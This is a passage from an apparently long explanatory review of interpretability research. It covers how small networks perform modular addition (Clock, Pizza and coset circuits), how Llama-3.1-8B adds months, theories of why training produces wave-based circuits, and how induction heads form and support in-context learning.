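The part in the second pair of brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. The first factor depends on the difference between the two numbers and sets the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. This factor can be negative, so the midpoints of pairs with the same sum can lie in opposite directions. On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 4 and 10 + 10 both give 8, but their midpoints are at 4 o'clock and 10 o'clock. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza.

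The neurons have to treat the two slices alike and double the half-angle. They can do both with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is approximately

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock score is the second factor alone. The table shows the correct answer's score for four pairs that add up to 8 on the 12-hour clock.

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
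|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 0 |

The points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 2 and 8, so a network with only this circle could not tell the two pairs apart, even though their sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles, each with a different frequency, helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one circle, it answered 32.8% of the questions correctly, and with three circles it answered 91.4% correctly. A Clock network with three circles answered all of them correctly.

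The evidence that the network used this algorithm is strong. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. A second test compared how a score responds to small changes in each of the two input points. The two responses should match in the Pizza algorithm, because it adds the points, but generally not in the Clock algorithm. Their average similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in an ordinary one.

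To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α × ordinary attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

Low values of α mostly produced Pizza networks and high values mostly produced Clock networks. The transition was fairly sharp and came at a higher α in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the layers of neurons more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight is still a single number.

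Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms, and many used neither. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left these solutions for later study, so the dispute over Clock and Pizza concerns only part of what their networks learned.

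### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock, Pizza and coset circuits all implement the same abstract algorithm, a description of a computation that does not specify how each step is carried out. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders.

Suppose a number from 0 to 11 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 0 when divided by 4. The first fact leaves 2, 5, 8 and 11 as candidates, and the second leaves 0, 4 and 8, so the number is 8. Both sets of candidates are cosets in addition modulo 12. A network could add modulo 12 by computing the sum's remainders for 3 and 4 separately, then selecting the one answer in both cosets.

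This method needs a modulus with suitable divisors, and a prime has none. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets, which they illustrate with the neighbouring moduli 66 and 67. Modulo 66, a wave with frequency 11 has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6, and these numbers form a coset. Modulo 67, its value is 1 at 0, about 0.996 at 6 and about 0.98 at 12. A neuron that follows this wave responds to these numbers almost equally, although they no longer form a coset.

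In general, for a frequency f that shares no factor with the modulus n, an approximate coset around c is the set

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of steps in each direction. The step size d is the number for which f × d leaves remainder 1 after division by n. Each step then moves the wave by the smallest possible amount, 1/n of a full cycle. For frequency 11 and modulus 67, d is 61, which amounts to stepping back by 6.

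For each of several frequencies, the abstract algorithm uses neurons to pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer. The network adds up the results, and the correct answer scores highest because it is the only number that fits well at every frequency. Clock and Pizza networks both do this, though they calculate the waves for each frequency differently. The coset circuits of Stander and colleagues also fit this description, since an exact coset is a special case of an approximate one.

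McCracken and colleagues' estimate of how many frequencies are enough comes from this formula:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here m is the number of frequencies, n is the modulus and ln is the natural logarithm. The calculation assumes that the frequencies are random and equally strong, which gives the correct answer a score of m. The correct answer must lead every wrong answer by at least a fraction δ of m, and ρ is the probability that it does. Both δ and ρ lie between 0 and 1. For a modulus of 113, setting ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 makes the right-hand side 3.86, which gives the four frequencies mentioned earlier.

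The logarithm appears because a network could easily mistake a wrong answer for the correct one only if the two are close at nearly every frequency. Each additional random frequency makes this less likely by a roughly constant factor, so a network can handle many more candidate answers with only a few more frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues tested this on three kinds of network, each with one to four layers: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention. To measure how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus, they trained transformers on moduli up to 4,013 and perceptrons on moduli up to 4,999, including primes, powers of two and numbers with many divisors. In all three kinds of network, it grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks trained on modulus 66 also favoured frequencies that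 give exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

One clear exception was a perceptron with a single hidden layer and a separate input line for each number, which learned about n/2 frequencies, or 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding another layer, or letting the network learn its own representation of each number, reduced this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know why. Their formula gives a sufficient number of frequencies, so the exception doesn't contradict it, but it does show that the formula alone cannot predict how many a network will learn.

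They conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate coset circuits for every finite group. Their evidence so far comes from addition and from Stander and colleagues' work on permutations, and they did not test the many groups between these two extremes.

### How different Clock and Pizza really are

A paper from December 2025 by some of the same researchers goes further and disputes that Clock and Pizza are distinct. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied all the neurons with the same frequency as one unit. They started from a formula for the total input to a neuron in the first layer after attention:

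cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Here φ and ψ are shifts that can differ from neuron to neuron. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the group's inputs can be reconstructed from the two coordinates of the midpoint of a and b. The inputs for all pairs then form a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ vary independently, the inputs contain the positions of both points and form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case gives the neurons the point for a + b, which they would receive if attention had already done the rotation. This follows from the assumed formula, so the argument depends on whether real networks fit it.

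Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For the frequency they show, the neurons' inputs formed almost the same disc as in the published Pizza network, and two directions explained more than 99% of the variance. The neurons were also most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered a sign of the Pizza algorithm. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the shifts were distributed similarly with ordinary and with constant attention.

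This is good evidence that neurons, not attention, do much of the multiplication even in supposed Clock networks. It agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that attention supplied only some of the necessary products. But the conclusion that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice" is too strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention carried a term for the sum of the inputs. They also repeated Zhong and colleagues' test of how scores respond to the two inputs and found that no threshold separated the two kinds of network perfectly, though they describe the difference as very strong in their table. The results fit a range of mixtures better than two separate algorithms or a single one.

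### Whether the shared description is too abstract

Any two networks that perform modular addition correctly match the description "gives the remainder of a + b after division by n". A sceptic can therefore object that researchers will always find a common algorithm if they leave out enough detail, so finding one tells them nothing.

This objection applies to part of McCracken and colleagues' case. They prove that first-layer neurons with wave-shaped inputs are active only on approximate cosets. But their definition of an approximate coset allows k₁ and k₂ to be as large as n, so the set of numbers for which a wave is positive always counts as one. They acknowledge that every such wave satisfies their theorem and that the proof is simple because the definition is so powerful. Their theorem therefore can't be evidence that networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

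The best reply is that a good abstraction makes predictions that could fail, and this one predicts that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically with the modulus. The measurements would not follow a logarithmic curve if networks memorized the addition table or the number of frequencies grew in proportion to the modulus. The curve still fit at moduli more than 40 times the 113 that Nanda and colleagues used.

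The prediction is less precise than the formula suggests, however, because researchers can choose ρ and δ. For n = 113, the formula gives:

| Probability ρ | Lead δ | Frequencies that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 |

McCracken and colleagues say it is unclear which values best describe real networks. The derivation also uses an approximation that works well only when a wrong answer comes close to the correct one at every frequency. The formula therefore predicts the shape of the curve much better than its height.

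How much detail to leave out depends on the question. The abstract algorithm predicts how the number of frequencies grows whether a network uses Clock or Pizza, but which sums a damaged network will get wrong depends on which of the two it uses. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each network to one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, but the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

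### Months and weekdays in a large language model

All these networks learned a single task from scratch. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for modular addition in Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model with eight billion parameters, by asking it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that the model represents months and weekdays in circles, which suggested that it might use something like the Clock algorithm, with a modulus of 12 for months and 7 for weekdays.

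The model instead used ordinary addition. It treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and then converted 14 to February. It used the same mechanism for weekdays, hours of the day and plain sums.

Feucht and colleagues showed this by swapping activations between prompts. When they inserted activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In the other direction, inserting activations from the August question into a plain sum tended to produce 14 or 114. Across all the months questions, swaps in this direction gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and they never made the model answer with a month. The model also kept 9 and 21 distinct at this stage, although both lead to September, and addition modulo 12 does not require that distinction.

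Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that follow waves repeating every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. These periods suit decimal numbers, and none is 7, 12 or 24.

Some of what researchers learned from small networks did apply to Llama. It also represents numbers as waves with several periods, and each group of neurons computes the sum for one period. What they learned about the modulus did not apply, probably because Llama had already learned ordinary addition from its training text and could reuse it. A small network trained only on remainders never has to distinguish 14 from 2.

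The circle of months shows why results from small models should be applied to large ones with caution. At the word "August", the model has a circle that looks like those in small networks, but at the point where it adds the two numbers, Feucht and colleagues could not find a circle for the resulting month. Such a circle appeared reliably only several layers later. A familiar structure in a large model is therefore a reason to test for the familiar algorithm, but only interventions can show whether the model uses it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes language models as collections of parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, which can duplicate or outweigh one another. So even if a large model contains the small network's circuit, another mechanism may determine its answer.

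Feucht and colleagues do not assume that other models add in the same way, and they did not investigate how Llama converts 14 to February. This conversion, the modular part of the task, seems to cause many of the model's mistakes. When Llama gave the wrong answer to a question such as "what month is twenty months after October?", swapping its activations into a plain addition problem showed that it had still reached the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time.

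## From how a circuit works to why training produces it

Nanda and colleagues showed that all five of their networks add by rotation, but could not explain why gradient descent arrives at rotation or why each network settled on different frequencies. Biologists have a standard distinction for this kind of gap. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of 25 August. What he called the proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air that arrived that day. He called the other causes ultimate: the warbler eats insects and would starve in a northern winter, and evolution gave its species genes that make it respond to such signals.

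A circuit is a proximate cause of a network's output, and the nearest thing to an ultimate cause is the training that produced the circuit. In a 2022 essay, the machine learning researcher Naomi Saphra criticized "interpretability creationism", the habit of studying a finished network as if someone had created it in its final form. A researcher with this habit may invent a purpose for a structure that is just left over from an earlier stage of training. For example, a copy of Nanda and colleagues' network saved at epoch 8,000 would have contained memorized answers and a growing circuit for rotation. Someone who saw only that copy could easily have mistaken the memorized answers for part of the algorithm.

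The comparison with evolution is loose, because natural selection acts on a population of reproducing organisms, while gradient descent changes a single network. But researchers know the exact rule behind every change to the network.

### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, takes up Saphra's comparison and proposes that learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of training, should explain circuits the way evolution explains organisms. It also compares learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology.

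The name "mechanics" comes from treating the weights as a position and the gradient as a force that moves it. The theory is meant to predict average quantities, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. One such quantity is sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. During gradient descent with step size η, using all the data at every step, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. This value is the limit of stability on a bowl-shaped loss, where each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs for curvature s. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, the factor is −0.9 and the steps close in on the bottom. At 21, it is −1.1 and each step overshoots further than the last. The rule predicts the approximate sharpness before training starts, but not what the network computes.

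For circuit research, the most useful part of the proposal is a list of four working assumptions that a theory of training might derive, limit or refute:

- Linear representation: features correspond to directions in the network's activations.
- Locality: features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network.
- Sparsity: each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs.
- Compositionality: complicated computations are built out of simpler, separate ones.

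The modular addition circuit shows why researchers should not take compositionality, locality, sparsity and linear representation for granted. The circuit is compositional, because the network adds up contributions from separate frequencies. It is only partly local, since most neurons respond to one frequency but each frequency is spread over many neurons. It is not sparse, because all five frequencies contribute to almost every answer. As for linear representation, the circuit needs two directions, a cosine and a sine, to represent a number's place on a circle, and neither means much alone.

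Discoveries about circuits have prompted mathematical work on waves in arithmetic tasks, the geometry of features, and the formation of induction heads.

Sceptics have two main objections. The first is that learning mechanics has so far mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. Its best practical result is a way to tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much wider one, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* concedes that the mathematics does not fully explain how well this works. The second is that a theory of averages is not meant to identify the algorithm inside any particular network, so it could succeed completely and still leave out what circuit researchers most want to know. The second objection is more serious, since a new theory can be expected to start with known facts, but it is weaker when theorists apply the same tools to a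 task whose circuit is already understood, as they have with modular addition.

Some critics would prefer a theory of data, arguing that whatever a network learns must reflect patterns in its training examples. The paper argues that both kinds of theory are necessary. Modular addition supports this view, because the data explain why waves appear and the random starting weights help determine which ones.

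### Phase transitions and selection

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, is a different mathematical approach to the same goal. Interpretability researchers have built a programme called developmental interpretability on it. They try to understand training as a series of phase transitions, sudden changes like the freezing of water, that depend on the shape of the loss landscape.

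Watanabe's theory is Bayesian. Instead of following one network through training, it asks how probability should be distributed over all possible weights after n training examples. Leaving out smaller terms, each region of possible weights has a cost:

cost = nL + λ ln n

L is the lowest average loss in the region, and n is the number of training examples. The learning coefficient λ measures how complex the solutions there are, and it is small when the weights can change in many directions without affecting the loss much. Probability concentrates where nL + λ log n is lowest. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and λ = 5, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 50. The simple solution is more probable until there are about 49,000 examples, when the complicated one becomes more probable.

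This explanation of sudden changes is attractive because one solution can replace the other without either changing. But applying it to training requires a further assumption, because the formula uses the number of examples rather than the number of training steps, and gradient descent follows one path through the possible weights instead of taking all of them into account.

If training resembles evolution, something in the network must be selected. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) describes starting from the idea that circuits are the units of selection and might even protect themselves from gradient descent. The essay concludes that this idea takes the hard part for granted, because its predictions vary greatly with what exactly counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment. It proposes working backwards from the intuition that the parts of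 a circuit survive or disappear together, by searching for parts that training selects together. Researchers could then discover a circuit's boundaries from training, which could help a field that has no agreed unit.

### Waves can solve the task

For modular addition, researchers have asked whether a solution made of waves exists, whether it is the best solution, and whether training reaches it. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other two.

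Andrey Gromov settled the question of existence in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) by writing down suitable weights for a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their total input. For numbers a and b, each neuron computes

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ))²

where w is 2πk/p and φ and ψ are the neuron's shifts, as before. The neuron's output weight for candidate answer c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). Multiplying out the square produces the term cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ), and multiplying this by the output weight gives

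½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + 2φ + 2ψ)

The first half is the Clock score and contains no shifts. Everything else the neuron contributes depends on φ or ψ, so it cancels when summed over many neurons with evenly spread shifts. This leaves the Clock score, which the network has calculated without attention.

He and colleagues worked out what happens if both numbers pass through the same input weights, which forces φ and ψ to be equal. Some of the unwanted terms then remain and raise the scores of two wrong answers, a + a and b + b. For 5 + 9, with p = 23 and every frequency equally represented, the correct answer, 14, scores 10.5, up to a common factor. The answers 10 and 18 each score 4.75, and all others score −1. The network still answers correctly, and larger weights make it more confident.

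### Waves as the best solution

Depen Morwani and colleagues studied which networks achieve the largest possible margin in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). A network's margin is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong one, on the pair of inputs where this gap is smallest. Enlarging all the weights enlarges the margin, so networks can be compared fairly only when their weights have the same total size. For a sufficiently wide network with squaring neurons, they proved that the largest possible margin requires each neuron to follow a single frequency, with its two input shifts adding up to its output shift, and the network as a whole to use every frequency.

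The theorem explains why waves are a good solution, because training with a very weak penalty on large weights favours large margins if it finds the best weights available. But the proof measures total size by summing the cubes of the neurons' lengths, whereas ordinary weight decay uses squares. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent reaches the best solution.

He and colleagues found a link between the best solution and the start of training. When all the scores are close to zero, the loss on a pair of numbers is approximately

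ln p − (score of the correct answer − average score)

From its first steps, gradient descent therefore increases an average version of the margin, which compares the correct answer's score with that of the average candidate instead of that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

### Strongest frequency first

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) tracked how the weights change during training in networks with one hidden layer that start with tiny weights. These networks often learn in stages, with long periods of almost constant loss separated by sudden drops.

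During a plateau, most neurons are dormant, meaning that their weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. Kunin and colleagues define a dormant neuron's utility U as the average match between its output and the network's remaining error. For the squaring neurons used in modular addition, a neuron whose weights have total length s grows according to

ds/dt = 3ηs²U

where η is the learning rate and U is calculated with the weights rescaled to length 1. The neuron's direction changes at a rate proportional to s instead of s², which is much faster while s is tiny. Each dormant neuron therefore turns towards a useful direction long before it grows. Eventually one grows large enough to affect the output, the active neurons reduce the loss together, and the dormant ones start turning towards whatever error remains.

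In Kunin and colleagues' version of modular addition, the network receives the number a as a fixed list of p numbers, shifted by a places, and must output the same list shifted by a + b places. Any such list is a sum of waves, and they proved that the direction with the highest utility is a single wave at the list's strongest frequency. Six neurons are enough to learn that frequency completely. The problem that remains for the other neurons is the same one with that frequency removed, so they learn the next strongest frequency.

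They tested this with 18 neurons, p = 20 and a list made of three waves. Their formulas give an initial loss of 6.56 and the values in the table.

| Frequency | Strength in the list | Highest utility, compared with frequency 1 | Loss once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 1/8 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1/64 | 0 |

The trained network learned the frequencies in this order, and a simulation of the two alternating steps closely matched its progress. Because the strengths can be calculated before training, this is a prediction of features from data.

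The result is for an idealized setup in which the neurons square their inputs, the network trains on all p² pairs, and the initial weights are very small. The proof also assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once. Kunin and colleagues have proved for only one simple kind of linear network that their two-step description matches gradient descent. In most modular addition experiments, the data also don't determine which frequency comes first, because each number is encoded as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and all frequencies are equally strong in such a list.

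### A race inside each neuron

He and colleagues analysed this case of equal strengths. Their theory also assumes one hidden layer, squaring neurons, the full addition table and small initial weights, but it uses the standard classification loss. Both numbers pass through the same input weights.

They write each neuron's random starting weights as a sum of waves. For every frequency, α is the size of the wave in the input weights, β is its size in the output weights, and D is the mismatch between their phases (twice the input phase minus the output phase). While the weights are small,

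dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D
dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

A frequency grows fastest when its phases match. The mismatch also shrinks as the frequency grows. If α and β start out equal and β has since grown by a factor R, then

sin D = sin D₀ / (R(2R² − 1))

where D₀ is the initial mismatch. By the time β has doubled, sin D has fallen to a fourteenth of its original value.

No frequency appears in another frequency's equations, so they grow independently, and the starting weights determine which one comes to dominate a neuron. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, one with matching phases and the other with phases 60 degrees apart. The mismatched one initially grows half as fast. According to the equations, the matched one becomes infinitely large after a finite time, by which point the other has grown only about tenfold. Real growth slows well before then, because the equations hold only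 for small weights, but the example shows how a modest early advantage can leave a neuron with a single frequency. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

The mechanism suggests why Nanda and colleagues' networks shared an algorithm but not their frequencies. The task favours waves in general, while the random start determines which wave comes to dominate each neuron. The mechanism also answers, for one task, the question about units of selection. Frequencies, which are much smaller units than circuits, compete within each neuron, and the results together form the whole circuit without any competition between complete circuits. In Kunin and colleagues' account, the environment is the remaining error, which changes whenever other neurons learn something.

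Experiments agree well with this picture. In a network with 512 neurons and p = 23, each neuron's input and output weights formed almost perfect waves with matching phases. These neurons used the standard ReLU rule, which turns negative sums into zero, instead of the theory's squaring rule. To test whether the difference mattered, He and colleagues replaced ReLU after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the neurons took absolute values or squares, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, when they passed on their input unchanged or cubed it. ReLU equals half the input plus half its absolute value, and the linear part cancels across neurons with evenly spread phases.

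This test uses the finished network, so it cannot show that squaring is a fair substitute during training. Because the network trains on every pair, it has no unseen pairs to generalize to, so the equations explain which features form but not the long delay in grokking. He and colleagues' network also used all 11 available frequencies, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five of 56. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and separate inputs use far more frequencies than most others. Theorists have therefore derived the circuit for an unusual architecture, and it remains unclear why other networks use so few frequencies.

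### Deriving the waves from the data

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that He and colleagues begin by rewriting the weights as waves. This assumes that waves are relevant to modular addition, which a derivation should establish. Wang and colleagues start from the training data instead.

The analysis uses statistics called probability signatures. For each value x of the first number, the main signature is a table of the probability that the second number is y and the answer is z. These tables determine the leading part of the gradient if the weights are small and neither input gives information about the answer by itself. Modular addition meets the second condition, because every answer is equally likely when only one number is known.

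In the complete addition table, the signature for x = 2 connects each y to the answer y + 2, so it shifts a list by two places. Shifts can be done in any order with the same result, and this means they share a set of eigenvectors, lists that a shift only multiplies by a constant. If shifting a list q by one place multiplies it by ω, then

q(y + 1) = ω q(y)

After p shifts the list is back where it started, so ω to the power p must equal 1. The only solutions are waves that complete a whole number of cycles in p steps. One can therefore derive the waves from the data without knowing the circuit in advance.

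When Wang and colleagues rewrite the weights in terms of these lists, the training equations separate by frequency. For one neuron and one frequency,

du/dt ≈ C w v̄ − λu

Here u, v and w are complex numbers that record the size and phase of the wave in the weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. The bar reverses a phase, C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. Similar equations hold for v and w. A frequency survives only if it grows faster than weight decay shrinks it. In the experiments, most neurons shrank to almost nothing while a few grew, and each neuron that grew had a dominant frequency.

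The complaint against He and colleagues is only partly fair. Any list of numbers can be rewritten as waves without assuming anything about the task, and they derived the separation of frequencies from the training equations. But they knew to try waves because earlier researchers had found them in trained networks, and they would have had no such hint for a task that nobody had reverse-engineered.

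Wang and colleagues checked their approximation in networks trained with p = 113, where the approximate gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They also compared their simplified equations with a real network that started from the same weights. About half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of those. But that comparison used p = 7, which allows only three distinct frequencies, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

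Experiments that trained networks with different kinds of neuron support the theory better. The theory implies that the squared part of a neuron's response is essential. Networks with squaring neurons generalized well, but those using tanh, an S-shaped function with no squared part near zero, generalized poorly. Purely linear networks could hardly fit even the training data. This test changed the neurons before training began, unlike He and colleagues' test.

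The signatures also explain why, when some training answers are random, the loss on those examples falls faster at first than the loss on correct ones. In a correct addition table, each answer appears once in every row and column. Random answers sometimes repeat within a row, and examples that share both an input and an answer reinforce each other early in training. The advantage is brief because the repeats do not form a rule that extends to new pairs. With suitable weight decay, the network eventually ignored the random labels and answered unseen pairs correctly.

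### Tasks whose structure nobody knows

If this approach worked in general, researchers could calculate the signatures from a new dataset, find the lists that all of them only rescale, and predict that neurons will specialize in those lists. Wang and colleagues tried this on XOR applied to the binary digits of whole numbers from 0 to 63. XOR gives 1 wherever two digits differ and 0 elsewhere, so 5 (101) and 3 (011) give 6 (110). Here the shared eigenvectors are lists of +1 and −1, known as the Hadamard basis, rather than waves that rise and fall gradually. Each list records whether a chosen set of digits contains an even or odd number of 1s. In the trained network, the neurons that grew did tend to each specialize in one of these lists.

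This passes the test of prediction in a small way, because the theory predicted the features without anyone first looking for them in a trained network. But XOR is an easy extension because, as with modular addition, the order of the inputs doesn't matter and mathematicians already knew the right basis.

Shuffles of cards would be a much harder test. The order in which shuffles are applied matters, so the corresponding tables do not share a full set of eigenvectors, and a theory would have to work with blocks of several dimensions. Kunin and colleagues leave this case to future work. Deriving the circuit from training would be especially valuable here because Chughtai's and Stander's teams proposed different circuits for the same networks, and training may lead to only one of them even if both can solve the task.

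Language violates the assumptions more seriously. Knowing one word often helps a lot in predicting the next, so the simple statistics that cancel in modular addition would dominate the early gradient. The signatures would also be enormous, and most combinations of words would never occur in the data.

The principle that networks first learn whatever explains most of the remaining error may carry over more easily, since applying it does not require recognizing the task's structure. For a linear network with one hidden layer, Kunin and colleagues can calculate which directions it should learn, and in what order, from correlations between inputs and outputs. For a simplified transformer with only linear attention, they predict that the network learns the directions along which the inputs vary most, one after another. These calculations work on data that nobody understands, but the networks are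 too simple to contain most of the circuits that researchers study in language models. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, theorists can solve the training of a network that is nonlinear in both its weights and its inputs in only a few special cases, and they have no common framework for those cases.

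## How induction heads work, how they form and what they explain

Researchers can partly derive how one circuit in language models forms. Its main part is an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues discovered these heads in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no neurons (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

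### Matching and copying

Suppose the input is "blue seven frog moon blue". The token after the first "blue" was "seven", so "seven" is a reasonable guess for the next token. Two heads in different layers produce this guess.

The earlier head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the preceding token and writes a record of it into the residual stream. The later head is the induction head. At the second "blue", it compares the current token with all these records.

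| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | blue | seven | frog | moon | blue |
| Record of the previous token | none | blue | seven | frog | moon |
| Does the record match "blue"? | no | yes | no | no | no |

The induction head attends to position 2 because the record there matches the current token, "blue". It then copies the token at that position, "seven", which raises the score of "seven". Without the records, the current "blue" could only match another "blue", and the head would copy "blue" instead of "seven".

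Elhage and colleagues divide the work of each head between two circuits. The query-key circuit determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value circuit determines what it moves from them. If xᵢ is the residual stream at the current position and xⱼ the residual stream at an earlier one, then

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ
information moved from j = W_OV xⱼ

where W_QK and W_OV are matrices made from the head's weights. To get attention weights, the head raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. In an induction head, W_QK compares the current token with the record at j, and W_OV copies the token at j.

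Researchers can check both claims in the weights. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the eigenvalues of every induction head were strongly positive for both circuits. The researchers also gave the model a random string of tokens three times in a row. The model could not have learned the order of these tokens from ordinary text, but its induction heads still attended to the right positions.

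One-layer transformers can copy only more crudely. Each head learns which earlier tokens make which continuations likely, but it cannot treat every combination separately. For example, if an earlier "keep" makes one head favour both "in mind" and "at bay", the same head must also favour "in bay" and "at mind". An induction head avoids this problem because its rule is the same for every token.

### The claim about in-context learning

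In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input without any change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most of this ability, even in large models. The paper measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

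They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. The rise came after roughly 1 to 3 billion training tokens in the small models and 2.5 to 5 billion in the large ones, which was perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through the large models' training. In the same period, induction heads formed and the loss curve had a visible bump.

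The models' predictions changed as one would expect. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

These changes might have coincided for some other reason, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position, which is what other positions match against, with the key at the position before:

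new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. The mixing replaces the previous-token head, so one layer should be enough for an induction head. One-layer models with this change showed the abrupt rise, and two-layer models showed it earlier than they had without the change. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, ablating a head in a trained model shows only that the model needs it at that point. Researchers can test whether the head's formation causes the ability to develop by changing when the head forms.

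Ablation gave the clearest results in small attention-only models, where nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their large models, but they found heads in them that met the strict definition, copying repeated random tokens, and also did more abstract things. When the model translated a sentence, one of these heads attended to the word in the original whose translation should come next.

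"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence as strong and causal for small models without neurons, but as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads provide most in-context learning in large models. The analysis used only about 15 saved copies of each large model, which made a coincidence in timing less surprising. The paper also suggests that models may learn to combine heads across layers at this point, allowing other mechanisms to form at the same time as induction heads. The altered one-layer models are evidence against this alternative at small scale, since they have no second layer to combine with. Other combinations could matter more in large models, which have many more heads.

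### How training assembles the two heads

An induction head depends on information written by a previous-token head, but that information is of little use until a later head reads it. Since gradient descent makes only small improvements, how it learns both heads is not obvious.

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) studied this with artificial text. They generated each letter from the one before, using the frequencies of letter pairs in Shakespeare, except after a few "trigger" letters. The letter following a given trigger was always the same within a sequence but changed from one sequence to another. A model can learn the ordinary pairs during training, but it has to look up the trigger pairs in the context. A two-layer transformer predicted the letters after triggers with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were fixed, compared with about 55% for a one-layer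 transformer.

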